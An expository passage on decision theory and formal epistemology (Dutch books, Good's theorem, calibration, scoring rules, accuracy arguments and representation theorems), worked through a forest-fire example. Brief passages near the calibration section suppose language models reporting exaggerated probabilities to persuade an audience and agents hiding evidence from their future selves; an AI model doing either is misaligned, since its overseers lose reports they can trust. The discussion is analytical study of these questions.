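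The same bets prove less about reflection because, in Briggs's view, they expose self-doubt, meaning that an agent suspects itself of incoherence, which may be entirely reasonable. Briggs shows that, given some idealising assumptions, reflection follows from the probability laws for an agent that is certain it will conditionalise on true evidence. Other agents should correct for the error they expect. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know he will make you certain of one outcome whether or not he knows. Your current credence in heads, conditional on ending up certain of heads, should be 0.95, which is the 0.9 chance that Persi knows plus half of the remaining 0.1 for a lucky guess. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that Briggs's test for telling incoherence from self-doubt is too demanding and counts some cases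 of self-doubt as incoherence.

Rescorla separates the two arguments differently. Van Fraassen's argument requires a bookmaker who cannot be wrong about the agent's future credence, though even the agent may be wrong about it. If both can be wrong, no set of bets guarantees a loss to an agent that conditionalises and obeys the probability laws, whether or not it satisfies reflection. Agents with any other updating rule can still be exploited. Rescorla leaves open whether Lewis's argument succeeds, but this result removes the main reason for thinking it proves too much.

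In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher also considers the Dutch book argument for reflection fallacious, but argues that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a shift in belief that violates the principle. Someone who expects a stranger to drug them has made no mistake, but someone who voluntarily takes the drug LSQ just before deciding how to get down from a roof probably has.

### Why free evidence is worth having

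Another argument for conditionalising does not involve a bookmaker. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that conditionalises and maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts. Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931.

Suppose the trust would lose 100 units of utility in a fire, and a firefighting crew costs 50 and prevents the whole loss. With a credence of 0.4 in a fire, the trust expects to lose 40 without a crew and 50 with one, so it won't hire one if it has to decide on 1 June. If it can wait until July without penalty, it will hire a crew after a dry June, losing 50 instead of an expected 60, but it won't after a wet June, when it expects to lose 20. Its expected loss is then 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 35, so waiting is worth 5 units.

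The proof generalises this. Write U(a | dry) for the expected utility of an act a given a dry June, and U(a | wet) likewise. Then

max [0.5 U(a | dry) + 0.5 U(a | wet)] ≤ 0.5 max U(a | dry) + 0.5 max U(a | wet),

where "max" picks the best available act. On the left the trust has to choose one act for both kinds of June. On the right it can choose one for each, and nothing stops it from choosing the same act twice. The inequality holds for any utilities at all, so the timber company, which might welcome a fire, has as much use for the weather report as the trust.

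An agent that updates in some other way loses this guarantee. If the crew costs 65, a conditionalising trust would not hire even after a dry June, because it would expect to lose only 60 without a crew. A trust that moves to 0.7 would expect to lose 70 without one, so it would hire. By its own June credences, its expected loss from waiting for the report is 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 20 = 42.5, which is worse than the 40 it expects if it never looks. If the crew costs 50, the faulty plan does as well as conditionalising, because 0.6 and 0.7 both recommend hiring.

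Good's result also holds for uncertain evidence. Suppose a glance at the sky raises the trust's credence in a dry June from 0.5 to 0.8. Richard Jeffrey's rule keeps the trust's credence in fire at 0.6 if June is dry and 0.2 if it isn't, and weights these by the new credences, giving 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. Graves proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that free information never lowers expected utility for agents that follow Jeffrey's rule.

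### Where the theorem fails

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion that informed decisions are always at least as good as uninformed ones "clearly false", and attributes the error to the proof's assumptions. One is that learning is neither good nor bad in itself. Someone halfway through a detective novel would pay not to hear the ending. Their utilities depend on what they know as well as on what happens, so hearing it would make them worse off even if it costs no money.

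Waiting for evidence can also leave an agent worse off because of how other people react. Suppose the crew costs 30, so that the trust would hire it on 1 June and lose 30. If the price stayed the same, waiting for the weather report would cut the expected loss to 25. But if the firm raises its price to 70 when it sees a customer waiting for the report, the trust won't hire even after a dry June, and its expected loss is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40. That is more than the 30 it would lose if the firm could see that it wasn't waiting for the report.

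The theorem also assumes that agents maximise expected utility. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise credences under the plausible decision theories for them, though much depends on how they approach a sequence of choices. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can also have reason to avoid free evidence.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may be false even as general advice. They propose instead that an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is rational only when it lets the agent do this. With a clear report, the trust can hire exactly when June was dry, but an agent that can't tell exactly what it has observed may be unable to make its act depend on the answer.

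### Accuracy as the goal

An agent that never makes practical decisions might still want its beliefs to be close to the truth. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that conditionalising maximises expected accuracy for such an agent, provided that its accuracy measure gives every set of credences the best expected score when the expectation is calculated from those same credences. Squared error meets this condition. By the trust's original credences, after a dry June, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while a forecast of 0.7 has one of 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.25.

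The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* starts from that condition on the measure, which implies that the credences that result from conditionalising on E have higher expected accuracy than any alternative when the expectation is calculated using those same credences. These are the original credences restricted to the worlds where E is true and rescaled to add up to 1. So calculating expected accuracy with the original credences, over only those worlds, ranks the alternatives in the same order. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's other goals, but it does assume that the agent wants accuracy or something that accuracy brings.

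### How far the norm reaches

Good's theorem supports conditionalisation for a wider range of agents than Lewis's bets do, because almost any agent that acts on its beliefs will sometimes face a decision that evidence could change. But the theorem assumes that the agent will still have the same goals when it acts. If the trust expects the timber company to take it over in July, the trust may prefer that the new management never see the weather report, since better information would help the company pursue goals the trust opposes. An agent that expects its own goals to change may have the same reason to keep evidence from its future self.

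These arguments also support making a plan more clearly than they support carrying it out. In June the trust has every reason to plan to move to 0.6. If it is at 0.7 in July instead, paying 70 cents for the ticket is right by its July credences and wrong only by its June ones. An agent has a reason to go back to 0.6 if it still considers those earlier credences reliable, but it may not.

Training might not penalise a failure to conditionalise, because it usually scores forecasts against what happens. If fires actually follow 70 percent of dry Junes, the trust's faulty plan will score better than conditionalising from its mistaken credences. Training would then reward the violation, although a system that started with accurate credences could conditionalise and score just as well.

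*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* compared two rules for choosing which data to collect, which always agree for a model that conditionalises exactly. For eight models that only approximate it, the rules disagreed on 26 to 80 percent of decisions. The loss from a disagreement did not correlate with the model's incoherence, but depended on its accuracy. In a separate comparison, TabPFN, a neural network trained to make predictions from tables of data, had the smallest prediction error on seven of eight datasets. On all five classification datasets, it was also at least about ten times as incoherent as a rival method that was generally less accurate. A developer who selected models by prediction error would usually have chosen TabPFN.

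## Calibration and accuracy

Prediction error, the measure on which TabPFN did best, and calibration both compare forecasts with what happens. Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherence can be checked without seeing any outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if fires break out on 70 percent of the days for which it gave a 70 percent chance of fire, and likewise for every other probability it uses.

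A forecaster can also be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose it gives fire a probability of 0.6 every day, and gives "no fire" a probability of 0.5 on odd days and 0.3 on even days. If fires break out on half of the odd days and 70 percent of the even ones, all three numbers match the frequencies. But the two probabilities add up to 1.1 on odd days and 0.9 on even days, so a bookmaker could take money from this forecaster every day.

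### Scoring forecasts

Suppose three people forecast fires in a district that has one on 30 percent of summer days. The clerk knows only this average and always says 0.3. The ranger watches the wind and humidity, and says 0.6 on 40 percent of days and 0.1 on the rest. Fires break out on 60 percent of the ranger's high-risk days and 10 percent of the others. The pundit distinguishes the same two kinds of day but exaggerates, saying 0.8 for the high-risk days and 0 for the others. The clerk and the ranger are calibrated, and the pundit isn't.

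The Brier score, named after the meteorologist George Brier, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a fire counts as 1 and no fire as 0. Lower scores are better. The clerk's is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

Here wₖ is the share of days on which the forecaster said pₖ, fₖ is the frequency of fires on those days, and f is the frequency over all days. The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration, so it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates days with many fires from days with few. The last term, uncertainty, is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events.

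| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk (0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ranger (0.6 or 0.1) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Pundit (0.8 or 0) | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.172 |

The pundit beats the clerk despite being miscalibrated, because telling the days apart improves the score by 0.06 and exaggerating worsens it by only 0.022. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) concludes that anyone looking for expertise should test forecasters by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone.

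The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting their true credence. Not every sensible-looking penalty has this property. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider a penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome. Under this rule, a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 minimises the expected penalty by reporting 1, which gives 0.40, compared with 0.48 for reporting 0.6.

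### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that coherent forecasters must expect to be calibrated. His forecaster has credences about everything it might ever observe, and conditionalises on each day's outcome before making the next forecast. If it forecasts the probability of a fire each day, it must be certain that its average forecast over any unending series of days will match the frequency of fires in the long run, provided we decide whether to include each day before we know its outcome. When the series contains the days on which it forecast roughly 0.7, this is ordinary calibration, but the result also holds for Mondays, or for days that follow a fire.

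The proof uses the fact that a coherent forecaster's probability for a fire is also its expected value for the outcome, counted as 1 if there is a fire and 0 if not. So by its own credences, its expected error is zero every day, whatever has happened so far. The errors behave like a gambler's winnings in a long series of fair games, and their average shrinks towards zero.

But this certainty is only the forecaster's own. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and, by their own credences, certain to be calibrated, but one of their forecasts will probably be wrong within days.

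The expectation is correct if the truth is among the hypotheses the forecaster initially considers possible and the forecaster can learn from the data which hypothesis is right. Suppose a forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of fire, independently of other days. If it starts by treating all values of that chance as equally likely, then after r fires in n days it will forecast a chance of (r + 1)/(n + 2) for the next day. If fires come in clusters but occur on 30% of days overall, its forecasts will still settle near 0.3 and be calibrated overall. But they will be too low on days that follow a fire, and checking those days separately will expose the error.

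Dawid wrote that his own theorem shook his confidence that the theory of coherence applies universally. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature it thinks the next day's high has a 50 percent chance of exceeding, but the high has exceeded it on 80 percent of days. The sensible response is to name higher temperatures. But a coherent forecaster already took this record into account when it chose today's temperature, so raising that temperature would mean giving the same event two different probabilities on the same evidence. Dawid concluded that correcting one's own forecasts in this way is incoherent, but that people should sometimes do it anyway, just as they would modify a medical diagnosis system that had begun to fail.

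He left open whether any coherent set of credences could be adjusted to its own record so well that it would never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) proved that none could. Kadane was less worried, because no finite record settles what will happen in the long run. The theorem also requires people to specify in advance how they would respond to every possible discovery, which he thought nobody could really do.

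The theorem also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that forecasters who learn every previous outcome always expect to be calibrated, but that forecasters without this feedback expect it only under a further condition. Someone who answers a thousand trivia questions before seeing any of the answers can therefore suspect that they are overconfident without being incoherent.

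### Calibration without knowledge

Suppose a fire breaks out exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. Each probability the forecaster gives then differs by at least 50 percentage points from how often fires follow it. No forecaster that follows a fixed rule can be calibrated when events depend on its forecasts in this way.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. If the outcome can't depend on the number drawn that day, the forecaster can get arbitrarily close to calibration on any sequence of events without knowing anything about the subject. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

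Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it could work out the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded. So the forecaster has a reply to every rainmaker strategy that keeps it well calibrated. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised strategy works against every rainmaker. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N, so a forecaster can guarantee an expected error of at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days.

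This proof shows that a strategy exists but does not identify it. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a simple one. The forecaster uses only round numbers such as 0, 10 and 20 percent. For each number, it keeps a tally of how many more fires there have been than that forecast implied. If it said "30 percent" on ten days and there were four fires, the tally for 30 percent is +1. If it said "40 percent" on ten days and there were two fires, the tally for 40 percent is −2.

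If any number has a tally of zero, the forecaster uses that number. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring numbers, the lower with a positive tally and the higher with a negative one, and chooses between them at random, giving more weight to the one with the smaller error. Here it forecasts 30 percent with probability 2/3 and 40 percent with probability 1/3. A fire would worsen the record if the forecast had been 30 percent and improve it if the forecast had been 40, and a day without fire would do the reverse. With these odds, the two effects nearly cancel in expectation whether or not there is a fire. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the method repairs the past record without predicting anything.

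Almost any agent can therefore be calibrated, whatever it wants and however little it knows, so calibration is poor evidence of knowledge. The same method doesn't guarantee a good Brier score. If each day has an independent 30 percent chance of fire, no method can get a long-run score below the clerk's 0.21.

A forecaster who knows something can become calibrated without losing that knowledge. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier days when the forecaster said the same thing. The pundit's forecasts of 0.8 would gradually become 0.6 and those of 0 would become 0.1, lowering the long-run score from 0.172 to the ranger's 0.15. They prove that, in the long run, this correction removes the part of the score due to miscalibration for any forecaster and any sequence of events. However, Dawid considered this kind of correction incoherent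 when forecasters apply it to themselves.

### More accurate in every possible world

Incoherent credences are always less accurate than some coherent alternative, whatever happens, though coherent credences can be inaccurate too. The trust's credences of 0.6 in fire and 0.5 in no fire have a total squared error of 0.41 if there is a fire and 0.61 if there isn't. The nearest coherent credences, 0.55 and 0.45, have lower errors in both cases, 0.405 and 0.605. As in the geometry of de Finetti's theorem, moving straight to the nearest point of the coherent set brings the trust closer to every possible world.

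Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, used this kind of result to defend the probability laws without appealing to bets. Joyce assumes that a rational agent must strive for credences as close to the truth as possible. If some coherent alternative is closer to the truth in every possible world, incoherent credences fail that standard, whatever their practical effects.

De Finetti and Leonard Savage had earlier imagined a miser who receives a dollar minus a penalty for inaccurate forecasts. They could choose any penalty, because a miser always wants to keep more of the dollar. Joyce has to show that the penalty measures inaccuracy, because otherwise an agent that cares about accuracy would have no reason to minimise it. Joyce also avoids assuming that agents maximise expected accuracy, which would make the argument circular, because expectations only make sense for agents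 whose credences already obey the probability laws. Hedden objected to a similar circularity in the Dutch book argument.

Philosophers disputed some of the conditions that Joyce placed on measures of accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, arguments like his now usually assume a strictly proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true credence is the only way to minimise the expected penalty. Predd and colleagues proved that if such a rule is continuous and adds up a separate penalty for each claim, then for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better in every possible world, and no coherent forecast can be beaten in this way. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, extended the theorem to rules that don't simply add up the penalties.

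The main problem for goal-independence is the premise that agents must strive for accuracy. A patient who would rather be hopeful than right may have incoherent credences about recovering, and the theorem shows only that other credences would be more accurate, which isn't what the patient wants. Joyce mentions several reasons why truth might matter to every believer. One is that a state counts as a belief, rather than a wish, partly because it aims at the truth. The norm would then bind every agent that has beliefs, but an agent could escape it by being guided by states that don't aim at the truth and so aren't beliefs.

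A further question is whose measure of accuracy to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) raises the question, for a related argument about outright belief, of why an agent should care about doing badly on a measure that is not its own. For credences, the theorem of Predd and colleagues partly answers this because it holds for every measure in a very large class, but it gives no answer for an agent that values none of those measures.

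### Forecasts that serve any user

An agent that doesn't care about accuracy for its own sake may still lose by acting on inaccurate forecasts. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that every user who takes the best action according to a forecast in effect applies a proper scoring rule to it. The user's expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. But users with different goals apply different rules, and a forecaster can score well under one and badly under another.

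Suppose the trust loses 100 if there is a fire and it has no crew standing by. Each morning it hires a crew if the forecast makes the expected loss greater than the crew's price. Its average daily loss then depends on whom it listens to:

| Price of a crew | Clerk | Ranger | Pundit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 50 | 30 | 26 | 26 |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 34 |

When a crew costs 5, the trust should hire one every day. If it listens to the pundit, it goes without on the days the pundit calls safe, and a fire breaks out on one in ten of those days. When a crew costs 70, the trust hires on the pundit's forecast of 0.8 when it shouldn't. In both cases the trust would do better with the clerk, although the pundit has the better Brier score. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that switching to another bounded proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem, because matching the clerk's score on any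 single rule doesn't guarantee that every user will do as well as with the clerk.

Someone who acts on calibrated forecasts could not have done better by taking the same action every day, whatever outcomes they prefer. Suppose a ranger forecasts the probability of fire each day. If the ranger is calibrated, fires break out on 60 percent of the days when the forecast is 0.6, so the best action for a probability of 0.6 is also the best single action for those days. The same holds for every other forecast. If the forecasts are not perfectly calibrated and utilities range from −1 to 1, the user's average regret relative to taking the same action every day is at most four times the calibration error, which is the average gap between the forecasts and the matching frequencies.

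*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) credits Foster and Vohra with the stronger result that forecasts are calibrated if and only if no user who relies on them has "swap regret". A user has swap regret if they could have done better by consistently replacing one of their actions with another, such as hiring a crew on every day when they went without. In a 1997 paper, Foster and Vohra applied calibration to repeated games. If players respond to calibrated forecasts of one another's moves, their long-run play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no player would gain from such a replacement.

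The best case for calibration as a goal-independent norm is that agents with different goals, such as the trust and the timber company, can use the same forecasts without the forecaster knowing what either wants. Foster and Hart compare a timid traveller who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 20 percent with an outdoors person who waits for 99 percent. Both can use a calibrated forecast in a city they have never visited. They also report that a large online retailer used an uncalibrated forecasting model for years, and its ordering staff had learned to buy more than the model suggested. When the company installed a more accurate, calibrated model, it lost money until the staff stopped compensating.

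A user who knows how a forecaster errs can correct for it. An agent that makes forecasts only for itself could likewise treat its own "0.8" as 0.6 and lose nothing. The harm comes from acting on miscalibrated numbers as if they were accurate probabilities.

Perfect calibration is more than users need. Suppose fires break out on half of all days and a forecaster always says 0.5, which is calibrated. Then suppose each forecast is moved a tiny, different distance towards the truth, to 0.5003 before one fire, for example, and 0.4998 before one quiet day. Because no forecast is repeated, each is compared with a single day's outcome, and the calibration error jumps to almost 0.5. Yet no user is worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose "U-calibration", which measures the largest regret that any user with bounded utilities could have. Considering only users who switch between two actions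 at some threshold is enough to estimate it within a factor of two. They also give a randomised method whose total regret over T days grows only in proportion to √T for every user with bounded utilities, which is slower than any method can guarantee for ordinary calibration error.

These guarantees still assume that the user's goals can be described by a utility that is bounded, depends only on the action and the outcome, and adds up over many decisions. A good long-run average is of little use to someone who has one irreversible decision to make. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the guarantees also require more than being calibrated about each outcome separately.

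Forecasts that leave users with no regret can also be less useful than others. The clerk's forecasts leave no user with regret either, but when a crew costs 50, the trust loses 4 more per day by following them than by following the ranger's. Calibration protects users from being misled, but they still need an informed forecaster.

### Believing and reporting

An agent's reports can be miscalibrated even if its credences aren't. Suppose the timber company has a credence of 0.6 in a fire but tells the county it is 0.9, hoping for permission to clear more trees. The company has made no mistake about fires, and if the county believes the report, the exaggeration serves the company's goals. The county's need for calibrated reports gives the company a reason to provide them only if the company wants to help the county or keep its own reputation.

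A proper scoring rule can give the company an incentive to report honestly. Under the Brier score, saying 0.9 when it believes 0.6 raises its expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.33. But this guarantees that honesty is the company's best choice only if it cares about nothing except the score. If it values the permit more than avoiding the extra 0.09, it will still exaggerate.

Reports can also be calibrated even when the beliefs behind them aren't. The forecaster who hedges between 30 and 40 percent may not believe either number. Dawid discusses forecasters who try to improve their record by "cheating", which means quoting numbers they don't believe. For example, a forecaster whose "70 percent" days have had too few fires might say 70 percent on a day when it is almost certain there will be a fire.

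Andrews and Sarkar make a similar point about language models, whose stated probabilities may not correspond to anything the model believes. Training that scores these probabilities with a proper scoring rule penalises miscalibration, but training that rewards a model for convincing its audience could encourage exaggeration like the timber company's.

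## What expected-utility theorems prove

Accurate forecasts don't settle what an agent should do. The trust and the timber company could rely on the same forecasts and still choose differently, because they want different things. The standard theory of choice tells both of them to maximise expected utility, and its best-known foundation is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries match a ranking by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes, if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms:

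1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportion.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

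The theorem shows only what follows if an agent satisfies the four axioms. Philosophers defend each axiom with separate arguments, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests whether language models satisfy all four.

### A utility scale from a few choices

Suppose the county could also offer the trust a strip of trees along the river. The trust likes the whole forest best, then half of it, then the strip, then nothing. As before, the whole forest has a utility of 1 and no forest has a utility of 0. The strip's utility is the chance of winning the lawsuit at which the trust would be indifferent between suing and taking the strip. If the chance of winning is close to 0, the trust will take the strip, and if it is close to 1, the trust will sue. Continuity ensures that at some chance in between, the trust prefers neither option, and completeness means that it is then indifferent. If this happens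 at 0.4, the strip has a utility of 0.4. Half the forest has a utility of 0.75 because the trust is indifferent between taking it and suing with a 0.75 chance of winning.

These two answers settle many other choices. Suppose the county lets the trust choose between the strip for certain and a coin toss between half the forest and nothing. By independence, the trust can replace "half the forest" with its equivalent, a 0.75 chance of the whole. The toss is then equivalent to a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of the whole forest, and the strip to a 0.4 chance. Independence also implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is better, so by transitivity the trust must take the strip.

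The general proof works the same way. Every lottery reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. This chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery where it is higher.

The utilities therefore summarise the trust's preferences rather than measure something further that the trust was trying to get. If an agent satisfies the axioms, the advice to maximise expected utility adds nothing, because whatever it prefers has the higher expected utility by construction. If it violates them, there may be no expected utility for it to maximise.

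The axioms also don't limit which outcomes an agent may want. If the timber company's preferences exactly reverse the trust's, they also satisfy all four axioms, with utilities of 0 for the whole forest, 0.25 for half, 0.6 for the strip and 1 for none.

### Deriving probabilities as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have specified probabilities, but the trust isn't given the probability of a fire. Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences satisfy a different set of axioms, they determine its probabilities as well as its utilities. He replaced lotteries with acts, which assign a consequence to every possible state of the world.

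Suppose the trust can win a prize by betting either that there will be a fire or that a spinner will stop on the red part of a dial. If it bets on the fire when red covers 59 percent of the dial, and on the spinner when red covers 61 percent, its probability for a fire is about 0.6. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* notes that Savage's theorem requires infinitely many states, though later theorems give similar results for finite sets of states.

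This method assumes that the prize is worth the same to the trust whether or not there is a fire. Decision theorists call this assumption state independence, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) declines to make it. A trust that has to replant after a fire may well value money more in that case. Compare two descriptions of it:

| | Probability of fire | Value of the prize after a fire | Value of the prize without one |
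|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Second description | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

In both cases a bet on fire is worth 0.6 and a bet against it is worth 0.4. If we rescale the value of every other outcome in the same way, the two descriptions always imply the same choices. Savage's theorem yields the first only because it assumes that the agent values each outcome the same in every state, which is an assumption about the agent's goals.

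### Which theorems mention loss

Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the cited theorems and found none that shows this. Neither Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's mentions dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain only an agent's credences.

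The complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose again that a fire would cost the trust 100 unless it hires a crew for 50. A ranger issues a warning before 80 percent of the summers that have a fire and 20 percent of those that don't. The trust's average losses under four policies are:

| Policy | Summers with a fire | Summers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Always hire | 50 | 50 |
| Hire after a warning | 60 | 10 |
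| Never hire | 100 | 0 |
| Hire only if there is no warning | 90 | 40 |

The last policy is dominated, because hiring after a warning does better in both kinds of summer. Of the other three, never hiring is best when the probability of fire is below 0.2, hiring after a warning is best between 0.2 and 0.8, and always hiring is best above 0.8. According to the theorem, a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a probability above zero.

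So an agent that avoids dominated policies will act as if it had probabilities. But the table already reduces everything the trust cares about to a single number for each case. If the trust cared about both trees and the safety of firefighters, and couldn't always rank combinations of the two, nobody could fill in the table. As EJT points out, the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent needs such preferences to avoid loss.

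EJT traces the belief in coherence theorems to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. His derivation overlooks completeness and continuity, and treats a lack of cycles as if it were transitivity. Money-pump arguments try to show that violating each axiom exposes an agent to loss. They may still succeed, but only if their assumptions about how an agent makes a series of choices hold.

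### Testing a finite record of choices

Savage's theorem requires an agent to have preferences between every conceivable pair of acts, and nobody can observe them all. Andrews adds that some axioms, including continuity, have no content when there are only finitely many options. He recommends theorems that apply to a limited record of choices, such as Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem about purchases.

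Suppose that on Monday green tea costs $1 a packet and black tea $2, and a shopper buys two packets of green and four of black for $10. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys four green and two black, again for $10. On each day, the other day's bundle would have cost only $8.

No utility function that always favours more tea fits both purchases. On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's bundle and spent the remaining $2 on extra tea. Since they didn't, they must prefer Monday's bundle to Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase implies that they prefer Tuesday's bundle to Monday's.

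Afriat's theorem generalises this test. If a shopper buys A when B costs no more, the purchase reveals that they find A at least as good as B. These comparisons can form chains, from A to B and from B to C. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference requires that if A is revealed to be at least as good as B, directly or through a chain, the shopper never buys B when A is cheaper. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when all of them fit some continuous utility function that rises with the quantity of each good.

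To check this, a computer looks for a utility uₜ for each purchase t and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra dollar at that point, such that for every pair of purchases

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

For the tea shopper, this requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

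Economists also measure how inconsistent a record is. On Afriat's efficiency index, where 1 is a perfect score, the shopper gets 0.8, because the purchases become consistent if we overlook savings of up to 20 percent. Andrews also discusses indices that measure how much money an adversary could extract. A trader who could buy at both days' prices could get each bundle for $8 and sell it to the shopper for $10 on the day the shopper wants it, making $4 from the $20 the shopper spends.

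The test needs some restriction on what the shopper wants, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could buy anything, and a constant utility function would then fit every record. Afriat's theorem assumes only that, for any bundle, the shopper would prefer some slightly different one. But that is still an assumption about goals, and an agent that already has all it wants doesn't satisfy it.

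Passing the test also reveals little about the agent's goals, since many utility functions can fit the same purchases. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a similar theorem for choices under uncertainty, which provides a test of whether one set of probabilities and one utility function fit an agent's investments. Andrews stresses that an AI system could pass such a test even if its probabilities and utilities were both terrible.

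### Acting "as if"

These theorems show that an agent's choices match those of a possible expected-utility maximiser, but not that the agent has that maximiser's beliefs and desires. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) compare such an agent to a bank machine, which we could describe as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

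They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and believes that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. His preferences satisfy every axiom, so the theorem assigns him his old beliefs and desires, but he no longer maximises expected utility by his actual ones.

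One might object that this isn't possible, because wanting something partly means being disposed to choose it. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this link is an extra assumption about psychology, which the theorem doesn't supply. They also doubt that belief and desire are tied so tightly to choice. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk.

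Lyle Zynda found a related gap in 2000. Suppose we replace each of an agent's credences p with 9p + 1, so that the trust's credences of 0.6 in fire and 0.4 in no fire become 6.4 and 4.6, which break the probability laws. Suppose we also evaluate options by a new rule. For each outcome, we multiply the utility by the new credence and subtract the utility, then add the results. A ticket worth 1 if there is a fire and 0 otherwise now scores 6.4 − 1 = 5.4, which is nine times its expected utility of 0.6. Every other option also scores nine times its expected utility, so the agent's preferences are the same. We therefore can't infer from those preferences that the agent's credences obey the probability laws, because credences that break the laws would explain them equally well.

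*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* replies that Zynda's numbers may describe the same credences on a different scale, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. This seems right for Zynda's example, but the reply doesn't cover the two descriptions of the trust that differed in how much it valued money after a fire. An agent that considers a fire as likely as not has a different opinion from one that considers it 60 percent likely, even if they make all the same choices. Philosophers known as constructivists deny this difference because they think credences are only summaries of preferences.

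Anyone who thinks credences are more than a summary of preferences needs more than axioms about preference to justify probabilism. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) would instead start with credences, use an accuracy argument like Joyce's to show that they should satisfy the probability laws, and then use them to explain why preferences should follow expected utility.

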